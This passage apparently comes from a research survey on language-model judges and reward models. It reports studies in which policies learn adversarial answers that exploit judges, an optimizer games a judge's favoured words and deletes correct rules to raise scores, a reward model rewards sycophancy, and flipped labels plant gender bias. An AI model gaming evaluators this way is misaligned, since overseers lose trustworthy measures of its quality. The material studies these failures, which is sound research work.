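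The copy's scores alone would not have been enough to show that the judge had improved. In an earlier design, the copy also answered yes or no, and training taught the judge to say yes more often. The judge's reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but its accuracy stayed at 73%. When the copy gave scores from 0 to 4 instead, the judge's reward rose less, from 0.48 to 0.66, but its accuracy rose from 72% to 79%.

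Liu and colleagues also trained a policy on preferences from the improved judge. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the policy scored 80.9% before training and 81.5% after. Training on the untrained judge's preferences instead lowered the score to 79.0%. The gain is small, but it is among the few direct signs that training an evaluator on another evaluator's judgments can help the next policy.

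### Answers that please both judges

A policy can also learn to exploit a weakness that a judge shares with the model it was trained to imitate. The controlled study *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used one language model as the standard of quality, trained judges to reproduce its judgments, and trained policies against those judges. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the policies learned to write adversarial answers that exploit how such judges evaluate text. These answers earned high scores from the original model.

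These answers also scored well on Arena-Hard, which another language model grades. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, a falling gold score revealed overoptimization, but here the gold judge gave the exploit high scores. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to one another while performance on independent criteria stagnates or declines.

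### Sycophancy in constitution-guided labels

Labels written by a model can also contain a flaw that the model was instructed to avoid. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Three open models each ranked a set of answers with the constitution as a guide and scored the same answers on the criteria. For each model, the researchers then fitted a reward model that predicts the rankings from a weighted sum of the scores.

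The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma 3 12B's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B, so the problem depended on which model did the ranking. Gemma's positive weight may reflect another quality that often accompanies agreement but is missing from the rubric, rather than a preference for sycophancy itself.

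Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the error and replace the reward with a penalty. They had the reward model pick the best of several existing answers to each prompt and trained each language model to imitate the picks. They then tested how each language model's rating of the same text changed depending on whether a user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties shrank the difference in ratings for all three models, even on arguments, which were absent from training. Some difference remained, partly because the models scored sycophancy imprecisely.

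Gaebler and colleagues also deliberately flipped some preference labels for job recommendations toward gender stereotypes. Ordinary neural reward models passed this bias on to the policies, which also gave more stereotyped film recommendations. The rubric-based reward models passed on very little of it, because their criteria could penalize unequal treatment but could not directly specify which gender to favor.

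The protection has limits. Picking from fixed answers is mild optimization, and a policy trained for longer could exploit behavior that no criterion covers. Also, a developer can correct a visible weight only after deciding that it is wrong.

### A wrong label that deleted correct rules

A single wrong label did more damage in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). The paper is a field report on systems that review contracts and code, not a controlled experiment. In these systems, one language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the changes that raise the agent's score, which often comes from a language-model judge.

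Human reviewers marked contract clauses that broke the rules, and software converted their feedback into labels. If a certain phrase was missing from a record, the software labeled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's written comment described a violation. It gave this label to an agreement that lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the judge followed the label and counted the report as a false alarm. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. This improved the agent's score, but the agent could no longer catch a real violation.

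In the loop, the wrong label changed how the agent handled every later contract, whereas in an ordinary test it would have lowered the agent's score by one point. Comparing the labels with the reviewers' comments would have revealed the problem. Testing on held-out cases might not have, since the same software could have mislabeled those too.

The optimizer could also find a judge's weakness without a wrong label. In another case, the judge favored certain words, and the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23% to 80%, but the agent found defects no more accurately than before.

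Wahi's code-review benchmark shows how hard it can be to tell whether a judge or its labels are wrong. Engineers scored 15 codebases, and a language model tuned to match them scored the other 39. With the best instructions, a judge matched 80% of the scores on the 15 codebases but only 52% across all 54. Wahi attributes the drop to tuning the judge on too few examples. But a model produced the other 39 scores, so its mistakes may explain some of the disagreement. Having engineers score a sample of those 39 codebases would help separate the two explanations.
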